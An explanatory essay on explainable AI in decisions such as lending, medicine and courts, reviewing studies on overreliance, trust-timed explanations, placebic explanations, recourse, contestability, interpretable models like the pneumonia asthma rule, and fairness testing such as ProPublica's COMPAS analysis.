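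chance that the advice is wrong × chance that checking corrects it × value of a correct answer > cost of checking.

The stakes in experiments are usually tiny. In Srinivasan and Thomason's *Adjust for Trust* (2026), participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, and the better of the two simulated AIs was wrong 29% of the time. Participants who corrected all of that AI's mistakes would have earned only an extra 0.29 × 10 = 2.9 cents per question on average. A doctor with a real patient has far more reason to check, so experiments may exaggerate overreliance. But hospital doctors are short of time, which gives them a reason not to check.

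The same reasoning may explain why the book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment gave a different result from the other two tasks. When the AI was wrong about a review, explanations of its answer raised people's accuracy by 5%, whereas in the other tasks they lowered it. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who saw such obvious mistakes learned to rely on the AI less.

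### Making people think first

A lender or hospital can also change when people see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied cognitive forcing functions, which make people deliberate before deciding, for example by having them give their own answer before they see the AI's. Srinivasan and Thomason describe such measures as effective against overreliance. The third apartment experiment is consistent with this, since people who had set their own prices first were not misled by the visible formula.

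Answering before seeing the AI's answer does not by itself make people rely on the AI only when it is right, though. Everyone in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments answered first, including doctors who diagnosed patients from written lists of symptoms. After each case, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, doctors who had first chosen a different diagnosis switched to the AI's wrong one 26% of the time, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Low trust led doctors to reject 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

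A short delay helped with overreliance. In the science-question task, which used people without specialist training, participants had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice whenever their trust was high (above 8). The wait reduced inappropriate reliance and improved their decisions. Showing "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the advice, when trust was low, had no such benefit. Participants apparently needed time to consider the advice, and didn't take it more seriously when the AI appeared to be working harder.

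### Learning from the results

In most experiments, participants never learn whether the AI was right, so they have little chance to learn when to believe its explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which people received the correct answer after each case. A typical experiment had no practice round and about 30 cases.

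Explanations were associated with better results when people also received feedback. With both, a person and AI together did better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.30), although the 95% interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

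This is the most encouraging finding in the recent literature, but it is based on only 24 results with both explanations and feedback. None of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their participants outperformed the AI, but they did just as well with a confidence score and no explanation. A positive result in experiments with both explanations and feedback therefore doesn't show that the explanations caused it.

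Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, found a clearer benefit in a different kind of task. They asked 213 people to adjust the settings of a virtual machine to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg. Participants had five attempts at each egg and saw the result each time. Explanations helped them succeed more often and in fewer attempts, whether presented as a chart, a list of rules or ordinary sentences. These explanations told people which settings to change and within what range, so they worked partly as instructions, and people could test them immediately.

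Lenders can rarely offer such feedback. A loan may take years to default, and a lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Radiologists may learn the correct diagnosis sooner, from a biopsy or an operation, but not for every scan. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning. An organisation could still train its staff on old cases with known outcomes before they use the AI on new ones.

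### Timing explanations to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason's main proposal was to show explanations only when people trust the AI so little or so much that they are likely to misjudge its answer. People saw reasons for the AI's answer when their trust was 4 or lower, and a counter-explanation, which listed reasons the answer might be wrong, when it was above 8. The language model GPT-4o wrote both. The researchers tested this on science questions with groups of 30 people and on diagnoses with groups of 20 doctors.

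Supporting explanations shown when trust was low reduced the rejection of right advice by 13 to 31%, depending on the task, and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10 to 19%. Counter-explanations shown when trust was high reduced the acceptance of wrong advice by 10 to 23% and improved accuracy by 8 to 20%. Using both gave the best overall results. Showing everybody supporting explanations all the time worked less well and made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate. The researchers suspect that constant exposure to misleading explanations made people lose confidence in the AI.

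The groups were small, and the clearest gains come from comparing only moments when trust was low or high. Explanations can change who reaches those moments, so the comparison isn't fully random. People who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. A 10-second pause also helped, which suggests that some of the gains could come from having time to think.

Using the method outside an experiment would also require knowing how much each person trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people after every case, which a busy doctor would probably not tolerate for long. They also tried to infer trust from behaviour, but none of their methods reliably detected when it was too high or too low.

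## Do explanations help the people being decided about?

Explanations make people more willing to accept a decision that goes against them. There is much less evidence that they help people overturn a wrong decision or get a better one next time.

A refused borrower can't override the model as a loan officer can, but an explanation might help them understand the refusal, accept it, contest it, or change something and apply again. Researchers have mostly measured acceptance, by asking people how fair a decision seems or how much they trust it. The evidence on understanding is mixed. Röber and colleagues note that people consistently rate counterfactuals as useful, but that some studies found no improvement when people were tested on what they had learned. To study contesting and reapplying, researchers have mainly asked people whether they intend to appeal and which advice they prefer.

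Participants in these studies usually imagine the decision. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice settings affected the people whose cases went through them. Evaluators had instead asked the people operating the systems.

### Trust in court rulings and the intention to appeal

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that they had received an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. Some participants read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives these averages on seven-point scales:

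| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Cognitive trust rose from well below the middle of the scale to just above it. People who had read an explanation were less inclined to appeal, but they still leaned towards appealing. A real appeal takes time and money, so these answers may not predict what litigants would do.

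The study did not test whether the rulings were right, so it does not show whether fewer appeals would be a benefit or a harm. Suppose 1,000 people lose in court, 200 of them wrongly, and half of each group appeals. If the appeal court makes no mistakes, it corrects 100 rulings and rejects 400 appeals. An explanation that made everyone a fifth less likely to appeal would spare the court 80 appeals that would have failed, but it would also deter 20 people who would have won. A better explanation would deter only the people whose appeals would fail.

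The results give little reason to think that the explanations worked in this better way. A general account of how an AI works gives litigants almost no information about whether the court decided their own case correctly. Yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the account of how the AI reached its recommendation, which lowered it by 0.93 points.

The researchers think explanations build trust by making the process feel fairer. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations show that a court respects people's need to understand a decision that affects them.

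Fair treatment has a similar effect when no AI is involved. In an experiment by Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023), participants who experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more than those who experienced an unfair one, and were less inclined to protest against the ruling. The gain in trust was smaller, and not statistically significant, among people who attributed the outcome of their case to external causes. A fair procedure might therefore do less to increase trust among litigants who blame the computer for losing.

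### Explanations without content

If an explanation works by making people feel respected, it may not need to contain any information. Psychologists have found that people comply with a request more often when it comes with a justification, even an empty one. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested this idea on software that recommends food in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They divided 30 people into groups that received a real explanation, an empty ("placebic") one or none.

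*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several experiments of this kind. In one, real and placebic explanations both made a system seem more trustworthy. In another, about removing online content, placebic explanations made people agree much more often with an AI classifier. In a third, placebic explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. The content of explanations mattered more when researchers tested performance. People learning to solve chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebic ones.

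*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) compared empty reasons with informative ones in a much larger experiment. Its 4,250 participants in Germany saw letters with official decisions about a daycare place, admission to a master's course and a refugee's request for a transfer. Some letters came from a named official, and others stated that the decision was fully automated.

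In the daycare case, every letter told a mother she had not got a place. One version added only that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations". Another gave the general criteria. The two most informative versions gave the criteria and a reason specific to her case. The causal version explained that the centres she had chosen were full, and the counterfactual version explained that she could have been offered a place if she had considered centres further away.

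The table shows how many points each type of reason added to perceived fairness on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reason:

| Reason given | Automated decision | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| General criteria | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Criteria and a counterfactual | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Criteria and a cause | 1.22 | 0.82 |

The empty reason had about a quarter of the effect of the causal one for automated decisions, and almost half for human decisions. People clearly respond to content, which is more encouraging than what the smaller studies suggest. But they had no way to check whether it was true. The mother couldn't tell from the letter whether the centres were really full, and a false claim that they were would presumably have seemed just as fair.

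Bad explanations can also lower trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised people's stated trust in a classifier. When the classifier made a moderate number of mistakes, explanations that didn't match its behaviour reduced trust, while more faithful ones had no significant effect. People can object to a nonsensical explanation more easily than to one that cites "applicable regulations".

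### Why a decision seems fair

People in Henning and Langenbach's experiment rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones, whatever the letter said. The gap was at least 0.47 points when the letter gave no reason or a general one, but only 0.17 with a causal reason and 0.21 with a counterfactual one. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found a similar gap between human and AI judges. It narrowed when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret and when litigants got a hearing. The gap seemed to come mostly from people believing that a human judge would be more accurate and consider the case more thoroughly.

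An organisation can also close the gap without explaining anything. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Even minimal human review of the algorithm's recommendation closed the gap, fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate.

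The result itself also strongly influences how fair a process seems. In Pfeuffer's experiment with 929 people, whether the outcome was favourable predicted perceived fairness and trust better than any other single factor, including how transparent the AI was. Henning and Langenbach asked separately about the fairness of the outcome and of the procedure, but the answers correlated at 0.88, so people barely distinguished between the two kinds of fairness.

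Perceived fairness therefore isn't a good measure of whether an explanation has helped someone. It can rise because people have better reasons to accept a decision, but also because a letter sounds formal or an official has looked briefly at the file.

### Spotting a wrong decision

True information can make a discriminatory model look better. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, the model is right 93.7% of the time. That figure can sound impressive to someone who doesn't know that predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time.

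The researchers showed 83 people the model's predictions for eight candidates. A baseline group saw each candidate's profile and a note about who built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was accurate, but none of the additions revealed how the model worked.

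People who saw the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups, and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Nobody fully worked out the rule, but 12 of 28 people in the baseline group noticed a problem involving race or gender, a higher share than in the groups that saw more information.

Correll and colleagues chose these details to mislead and left out measures that would have exposed the model, such as feature importance scores. The experiment shows how a dishonest organisation could use explanations, but it doesn't show that an honest organisation's explanations would fail in the same way. The participants also saw eight decisions, so they could look for a pattern, which most refused candidates can't do because they see only the decision about themselves.

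### What a person needs to contest a decision

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as giving people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. They leave it to experts to show that the model as a whole is reliable, but the person contesting a decision has to find the error in their own case. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation.

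The example lender, whose pass mark is 620, shows why. Suppose an applicant earns 52,000 and has never missed a payment, but a clerk has mistakenly recorded one as missed. The false entry lowers the applicant's score from 624 to 594, so the lender refuses the loan.

If the lender's search treats 20,000 of income as equivalent to one missed payment, the closest counterfactual is an income of 65,000, and the lender truthfully tells the applicant that they would have passed with that income. The applicant may spend years trying to earn more and never learn about the clerk's mistake, which a copy of their record would have revealed at once.

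*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines the more hopeful idea that people can contest decisions by combining explanations with common sense. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chance of approval. That seems absurd, so the applicant suspects a fault in the model. But at best this shows that the model is wrong about some cases like the applicant's, so the lender can admit the fault and still insist that this refusal was correct.

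Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards:

- **Incorrect data.** The lender had a fact wrong, and correcting it would change the decision.
- **Overlooked evidence.** The applicant has relevant information that the model didn't consider, and it would reverse the decision.
- **Predictive multiplicity.** Other models with equally good support would have approved the applicant.

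Predictive multiplicity is the most contentious ground for challenging a decision. Equally accurate models can disagree about individual applicants (the Rashomon effect), so applicants rejected near the cut-off may often find one that would have approved them. A lender that approved all of these applicants would take on more risk than it intended. It could reasonably argue that it has to set a cut-off somewhere, but an applicant could respond that its choice of model was arbitrary.

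Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of changes on the model themselves. The applicant with the false record could set missed payments to zero and see the refusal change to an approval. But they would first have to suspect that the record was wrong, so this works best when people also have access to the data.

### Recourse and why it can fail

Recourse means steps a person can take to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. A person who seeks recourse accepts the lender's refusal and tries to qualify next time, rather than contesting it as wrong. Recourse advice is usually based on counterfactuals.

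A counterfactual can be correct but useless as advice. Nobody can become younger or undo a missed payment. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have earned an interview. Some applicants can't afford to take an unpaid internship because they have to pay rent.

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a way to find out what changes a particular person would accept. Interviewers offered two routes to a loan, such as raising income from $5,000 to $5,500 or asking for $9,000 instead of $10,000. If the person preferred to raise their income, the interviewers increased the target to $6,000, then $6,500, until the person switched to the other route or rejected both. The interviewers took the last target the person preferred as that person's limit.

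Even achievable advice can fail if it doesn't account for cause and effect. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites Karimi and colleagues' argument that counterfactuals show people where they need to get to, but not how to get there. An ordinary counterfactual changes some inputs and holds the others fixed, which is rarely possible in real life. Suppose the example lender also deducts 10 points from applicants who have been in their current job for less than a year. It tells a refused applicant that they would pass with an income of 50,000 and a clean record. The applicant clears their record and moves to a job that pays 50,000, but loses 10 points for changing jobs. They score 610, and the lender refuses them again.

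Freiesleben and colleagues describe recourse as successful when it leads the lender to approve the loan and the borrower to repay it. Asking for a higher credit limit, for example, may get the loan approved without making the borrower more likely to repay it. An applicant who gets a loan they can't repay may be worse off than if the lender had refused.

Recourse can also stop working when the lender changes its model. A search for the smallest change the applicant could make finds a point right at the cut-off, so even a small change in the model can lead to a rejection. Suppose the applicant stays in the same job and takes a year to reach 50,000 with a clean record, which would have scored exactly the 620 needed. During that year, the lender has retrained its model on newer loans, and each thousand of income above 40,000 is now worth 1.8 points instead of 2. The applicant scores 618 and fails.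 Advice to reach 55,000 would have left enough margin, since that income scores 627 under the new model, but it would have required more work. The lender could instead promise to honour the old terms for a year, but it would then approve some people who are too risky under its new model.

Studies of how people respond to recourse have mostly asked them for their opinions. According to the summary in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people generally find counterfactuals easier to act on than lists of important inputs, especially after a refusal. But a counterfactual that doesn't suit the person's needs may be worse than such a list. People also prefer personalised plans and are more satisfied when they can state their preferences.

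One study in that summary found that people were more likely to accept an automated decision if the recourse advice seemed reasonable. Differences in how easy the advice was to follow mattered only when it was hard to follow, which suggests that people mainly care whether they can follow it at all. These findings can help lenders write better advice, but they don't show that advice which makes people more likely to accept a refusal also helps them get a loan.

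### Dignity and procedural justice

Some philosophers and legal scholars think people deserve explanations even if the explanations don't change the outcome. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons for letting litigants contest rulings. The instrumental reason is that it corrects errors. The intrinsic reason is that it respects litigants' dignity. Some theories base this dignity on people's capacity to reason and decide for themselves, and others base it on their relationships with the rest of society. On the intrinsic view, a litigant who deserved to lose still benefits from hearing the court's reasons and being able to answer them.

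Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, and regards the ability to contest decisions as central to it. Huang and Grote call this defence influential. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano make a related case for recourse. They argue that people can plan their lives only if society works in a regular, understandable and correctable way, so people need to know how to avoid an unfavourable decision in future. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien argue that recourse matters because it gives people real options, so the advice must be varied and within their reach.

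Critics object that a right to explanation would hold algorithms to a higher standard than human officials, who often explain very little. Grote and Paulo doubt that most people have the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret explanations of algorithms. Huang and Grote reply that counterfactuals are easier to understand, since children learn between the ages of about five and twelve to reason about what might have happened. That is fair, but the applicant with the false record would have understood the advice to earn 65,000 and still not found the mistake.

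The Dublin study gives the dignity argument some support, because explanations made people feel respected. But questionnaires can't establish that an organisation has respected anyone, since even citing "applicable regulations" made decisions seem fairer. If dignity depends on being able to answer the reasons for a decision, the explanation has to give the real reasons. A litigant who rebuts a plausible reason that played no part in the ruling may feel heard, but has had no chance to challenge the reasons that decided the case.

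## Do explanations expose errors and discrimination?

Experts who read interpretable models have found dangerous errors that test scores did not reveal. Post-hoc explanations have a poorer record in controlled tests, where people usually missed faults that nobody had told them to look for. Comparing a model's results for different groups is a more reliable way to find discrimination than reading an explanation, and it also works on black boxes.

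### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. On one of the project's datasets, neural networks had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which made them strong candidates for a clinical trial.

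The team was also testing a less accurate model made of readable rules. Caruana recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that one rule it learned was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied them that treatment.

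Testing the model on held-back patients could not reveal the problem, because they had received the same care as the patients in the training data. On such data, a model is more accurate if it predicts a low risk for asthmatics. Whether that prediction is a mistake depends on how it is used. In his slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the unedited model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before it is used to guide treatment.

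The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they had no way to know what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, a network might have recommended sending them home. They therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

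Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM with ten pairwise interactions to 14,199 of the project's patients. Its AUROC was 0.858, slightly above the 0.849 of boosted trees and the 0.846 of a random forest. It learned the asthma pattern as well, but the researchers could see it on a plot and edit it. Each curve in the model adds to or subtracts from a risk score s, which becomes a probability through the formula

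risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Suppose a patient's other terms add up to −2.0 and asthma contributes −0.3, for a total of −2.3 and a predicted risk of 9.1%. Deleting the asthma term raises the prediction to 11.9%, and changing it to +0.3 raises it to 15.4%. The data can't show which value is right because hospitals had treated most of the patients with asthma intensively, so doctors have to choose it based on what they know about asthma.

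The other plots exposed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The hospitals had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

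This example is persuasive evidence that people can learn from a readable model, but it is only one case, and it depended on doctors who already knew that asthma is dangerous. The GAM had 56 terms, and nobody knows how many harmful patterns its readers overlooked. Caruana and colleagues also warn against interpreting the curves as causal effects. The original rule came from a model less accurate than the networks it cast doubt on. An organisation that wants to keep its black box could therefore train a readable model on the same data and ask experts to check it for problems.

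### Repairing a model that missed women's heart attacks

The heart-attack study in which an EBM matched the accuracy of black boxes also tested whether editing a model can make it fairer. Bin Tareaf and colleagues set a single threshold intended to flag at least 85% of the people who had had a heart attack. At that threshold, the EBM flagged 89.0% of the men who had had one but only 75.4% of the women. Over five random splits of the data, the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points. XGBoost, a black box, had almost the same gap.

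The researchers then tried several fixes. The table shows the average gap and the specificity after each one. Specificity is the share of people without a heart attack whom the model did not flag.

| Model | Repair | Gap in detection | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | None | 0.128 | 67.9% |
| EBM | Halve the terms involving sex | 0.041 | 67.0% |
| EBM | Delete the terms involving sex | 0.043 | 64.8% |
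| EBM | Delete them and adjust the intercept for each sex | 0.010 | 66.4% |
| EBM | Separate thresholds for men and women | 0.013 | 66.3% |
| XGBoost | None | 0.127 | 67.9% |
| XGBoost | Separate thresholds for men and women | 0.011 | 66.4% |

The best edit to the EBM reduced the gap to 0.010, but separate thresholds for women and men did practically the same for XGBoost, without anyone inspecting the model. This is unsurprising, because the intercept is a constant added to everybody's score, so adjusting it for each sex amounts to setting separate thresholds. If the threshold is a risk of 50%, adding 0.5 to every woman's score has the same effect as lowering the women's threshold to 1/(1 + e^0.5), or about 38%.

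Interpretability made the repair easier to inspect. The researchers could save every edit in a log that an auditor can check and reverse. They could also see that the EBM combined sex with age, general health and smoking. But they discovered the gap by counting detected cases, which they could do just as well for XGBoost. Each repair produced about 15 more false alarms per 1,000 people without a heart attack.

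### Proxies

Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of 0.043, because other inputs from the survey, such as height and weight, carry information about sex. An input that stands in for another is called a proxy.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues treat the 0.043 gap as disparity that deleting the sex terms failed to remove. Their figures suggest that the deletion may instead have reversed the gap. Halving the sex terms reduced it by 0.087. If removing the other half had a similar effect, the gap would have passed zero and reached about 0.04 in the other direction, with the model missing more of the men's cases. The published gaps give only the size of the difference, not its direction, so they can't show which interpretation is right. Either way, a model that made no direct use of sex still detected men's and women's heart attacks at different rates.

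A lender could have the same problem. Suppose its scoring model doesn't use sex as an input but deducts 20 points for a career break, which 30% of female applicants and 5% of male applicants have had. The deduction would lower women's scores by 6 points on average and men's by 1, but a faithful explanation would show that sex contributed nothing to anyone's score.

It is also a mistake to conclude that a model harms people just because it uses sex or race directly. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) point out in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that leaving out sensitive inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair results. They cite real cases in which including such inputs could make disadvantaged groups better off.

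Discrimination can also enter before training begins. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort its applicants. The program learned from the school's past admissions and reproduced the staff's bias against women and people with an immigrant background. In another example, a company defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If poorer employees live further away and depend on unreliable transport, a model that predicts lateness perfectly will still put them at a disadvantage. An explanation of that model might include commute length, but it wouldn't show that the company's choice to judge employees by lateness was questionable.

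Some researchers are designing explanations specifically to expose proxies. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proposes a method that matches people from different groups who have the same "aptitude" for the task, then identifies inputs that act as unjustified proxies. The method relies on background knowledge, so people still have to decide what counts as aptitude. Sonna and Grastien demonstrate it on examples from a German credit dataset.

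### Finding a fault without knowing what it is

Post-hoc explanations have exposed shortcuts in models in some well-known cases. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image model recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But the researchers had chosen the training photographs to produce that fault, so they knew what to look for.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the harder case, in which the spurious correlation is not known in advance, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added an irrelevant cue (a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. In one task, networks estimated children's stage of development from hand X-rays, and the tag appeared on every image of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding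 the cue to other images changed its answer to the category associated with that cue more than 85% of the time.

When an image contained the tag, saliency maps could usually highlight it. But they also tended to highlight the tag for networks that ignored it, which would raise false alarms. Every type of explanation struggled to reveal a network's reliance on blur. When the researchers compared explanations of images without the cue, as someone unaware of it might do, they found no conclusive sign that the network relied on it.

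The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants received a warning about possible irrelevant cues. These are the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
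|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of chosen concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to the neutral 3, but people who saw the influential training images were equally neutral about the sound model. Only participants who received both a warning and TCAV explanations rejected the faulty model. TCAV measures how much a concept, such as stripes, affects the network's answer, but the user has to name the concept first.

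*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, concluding that some post-hoc methods may be able to detect unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. A good score would show that an explanation contains evidence of the fault, but a person would still have to notice it.

The doctors in the pneumonia project hadn't suspected the asthma pattern either, but their task was easier because they could read a list of rules about familiar medical facts. A radiologist has no comparable list to read because the individual pixels of an X-ray don't represent such facts.

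### Judging fairness from an explanation

Explanations can change how fair a model seems without changing how fairly it treats people. Schoeffer and colleagues recruited 600 people online to read 14 short biographies and decide, with advice from an AI, whether each described a professor or a teacher. The advice was right for eight biographies and wrong for six. The errors followed gender stereotypes, with the AI labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

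Two models gave this same advice. One relied on words related to the job, such as "faculty", and the other on words associated with gender, such as "husband". Participants saw either no explanation or one model's important words highlighted by LIME. Those who saw the first model's words rated its fairness 3.53 out of 5 on average, and those who saw the second's rated it 2.54, although both models had made the same mistakes about the same people.

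Those who rated the AI as least fair overrode 52% of its advice, compared with 31% among those who rated it fairest, but they were no better at choosing which advice to override. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with the job-related words and 58.0% with the gendered ones, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Without explanations, people mistook female professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than male professors. But the gap fell to 9.7 points when they saw the gendered words, because they misjudged fewer women and more men.

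Proxies make bias harder to notice. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) analysed the answers of 350 people who had predicted whether borrowers would repay on time. The AI predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time. Some participants saw each borrower's gender. Others instead saw a proxy for gender, the borrower's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Explanations helped participants notice the bias when the AI used gender directly, but not when it used the university. In both cases, participants who saw explanations approved fewer women than those who did not. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may have helped participants rationalise the AI's unfair predictions.

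The researchers then told participants about the gap between men and women and, in some groups, which universities were associated with women. When the bias operated through the university, these disclosures made participants who also had explanations more aware of the unfairness, and their decisions became fairer. The researchers had obtained this information, which the explanations lacked, by counting the model's predictions for each gender.

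In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision-Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people without expertise made parole decisions with and without an AI's help. Their decisions showed less sex and ethnic bias when they saw the AI's advice with a chart of its possible ethnic bias than when they decided alone. But the advice itself was balanced between groups, and adding the chart made decisions only marginally fairer than they were with the advice alone. The researchers produced the charts with a random number generator, so the experiment shows how people react to a warning about bias but not whether such a chart would expose bias in a real model.

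Correll and colleagues found that accuracy statistics made a bar-exam model seem fairer, even though it predicted that every Black man would fail. People who saw the statistics rated its racial fairness 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.9 among those who didn't. A table of predicted pass rates by race and gender would have exposed the bias at once.

### COMPAS and the testing of outcomes

The best-known test of this kind examined COMPAS, whose formula is a trade secret. In 2016, journalists at the American news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and used public records to find out who had been arrested again within two years. They needed only the scores, the outcomes and each person's race. Their data gave these results:

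| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high risk, among those not re-arrested | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those re-arrested | 28% | 48% |
| Re-arrested, among those rated medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that a given rating meant about the same for both races, as the third row shows. Both descriptions of the data are correct. When re-arrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally can't meet both standards.

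Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people each, and 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second will be re-arrested. In each group, the tool flags 60% of those who will be re-arrested, and 60% of the people it flags are re-arrested. It flags 500 people in the first group, 300 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who are not re-arrested, or 40%. It flags 300 people in the second group, 180 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who are not re-arrested, or 17%. The tool is equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's standard, which compares the share of flagged people who are re-arrested, but unequal by ProPublica's, which compares the share of people not re-arrested who were flagged. Explaining how the tool works wouldn't settle which standard should count, because that is a moral question.

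The same conflict arose in the heart-attack study. When its researchers nearly eliminated the gap in detection between men and women, the gap in the share of flagged people who had really had a heart attack grew from 0.038 to 0.070.

ProPublica also fitted a formula to the COMPAS scores to work out how they were produced, and found that race was still associated with higher scores after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objected that this formula was another post-hoc explanation, which could attribute the scores to race even if COMPAS doesn't use it. The objection is good, but it doesn't affect the table of error rates, which anyone can calculate without knowing how COMPAS works.

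Testing outcomes doesn't identify the cause of a disparity, and the recorded outcomes may be biased. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that if police concentrate on certain ethnic groups and neighbourhoods, police records will over-represent those groups and neighbourhoods. A lender can't calculate error rates for the applicants it refused, but it can compare approval rates. Under a common American guideline, there is evidence of adverse impact if one group's rate is below 80% of another's. The AI in Goyal and colleagues' experiment would fail this test, because its 40% rate for one group is only two-thirds of its 60% rate for the other.

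### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Goyal and colleagues note that US law forbids lenders to consider gender in loan decisions, so a lender that finds such a gap can't copy the separate thresholds from the heart-attack study. It can instead look for what is often called a less discriminatory alternative, a different model that predicts as well but produces a smaller gap.

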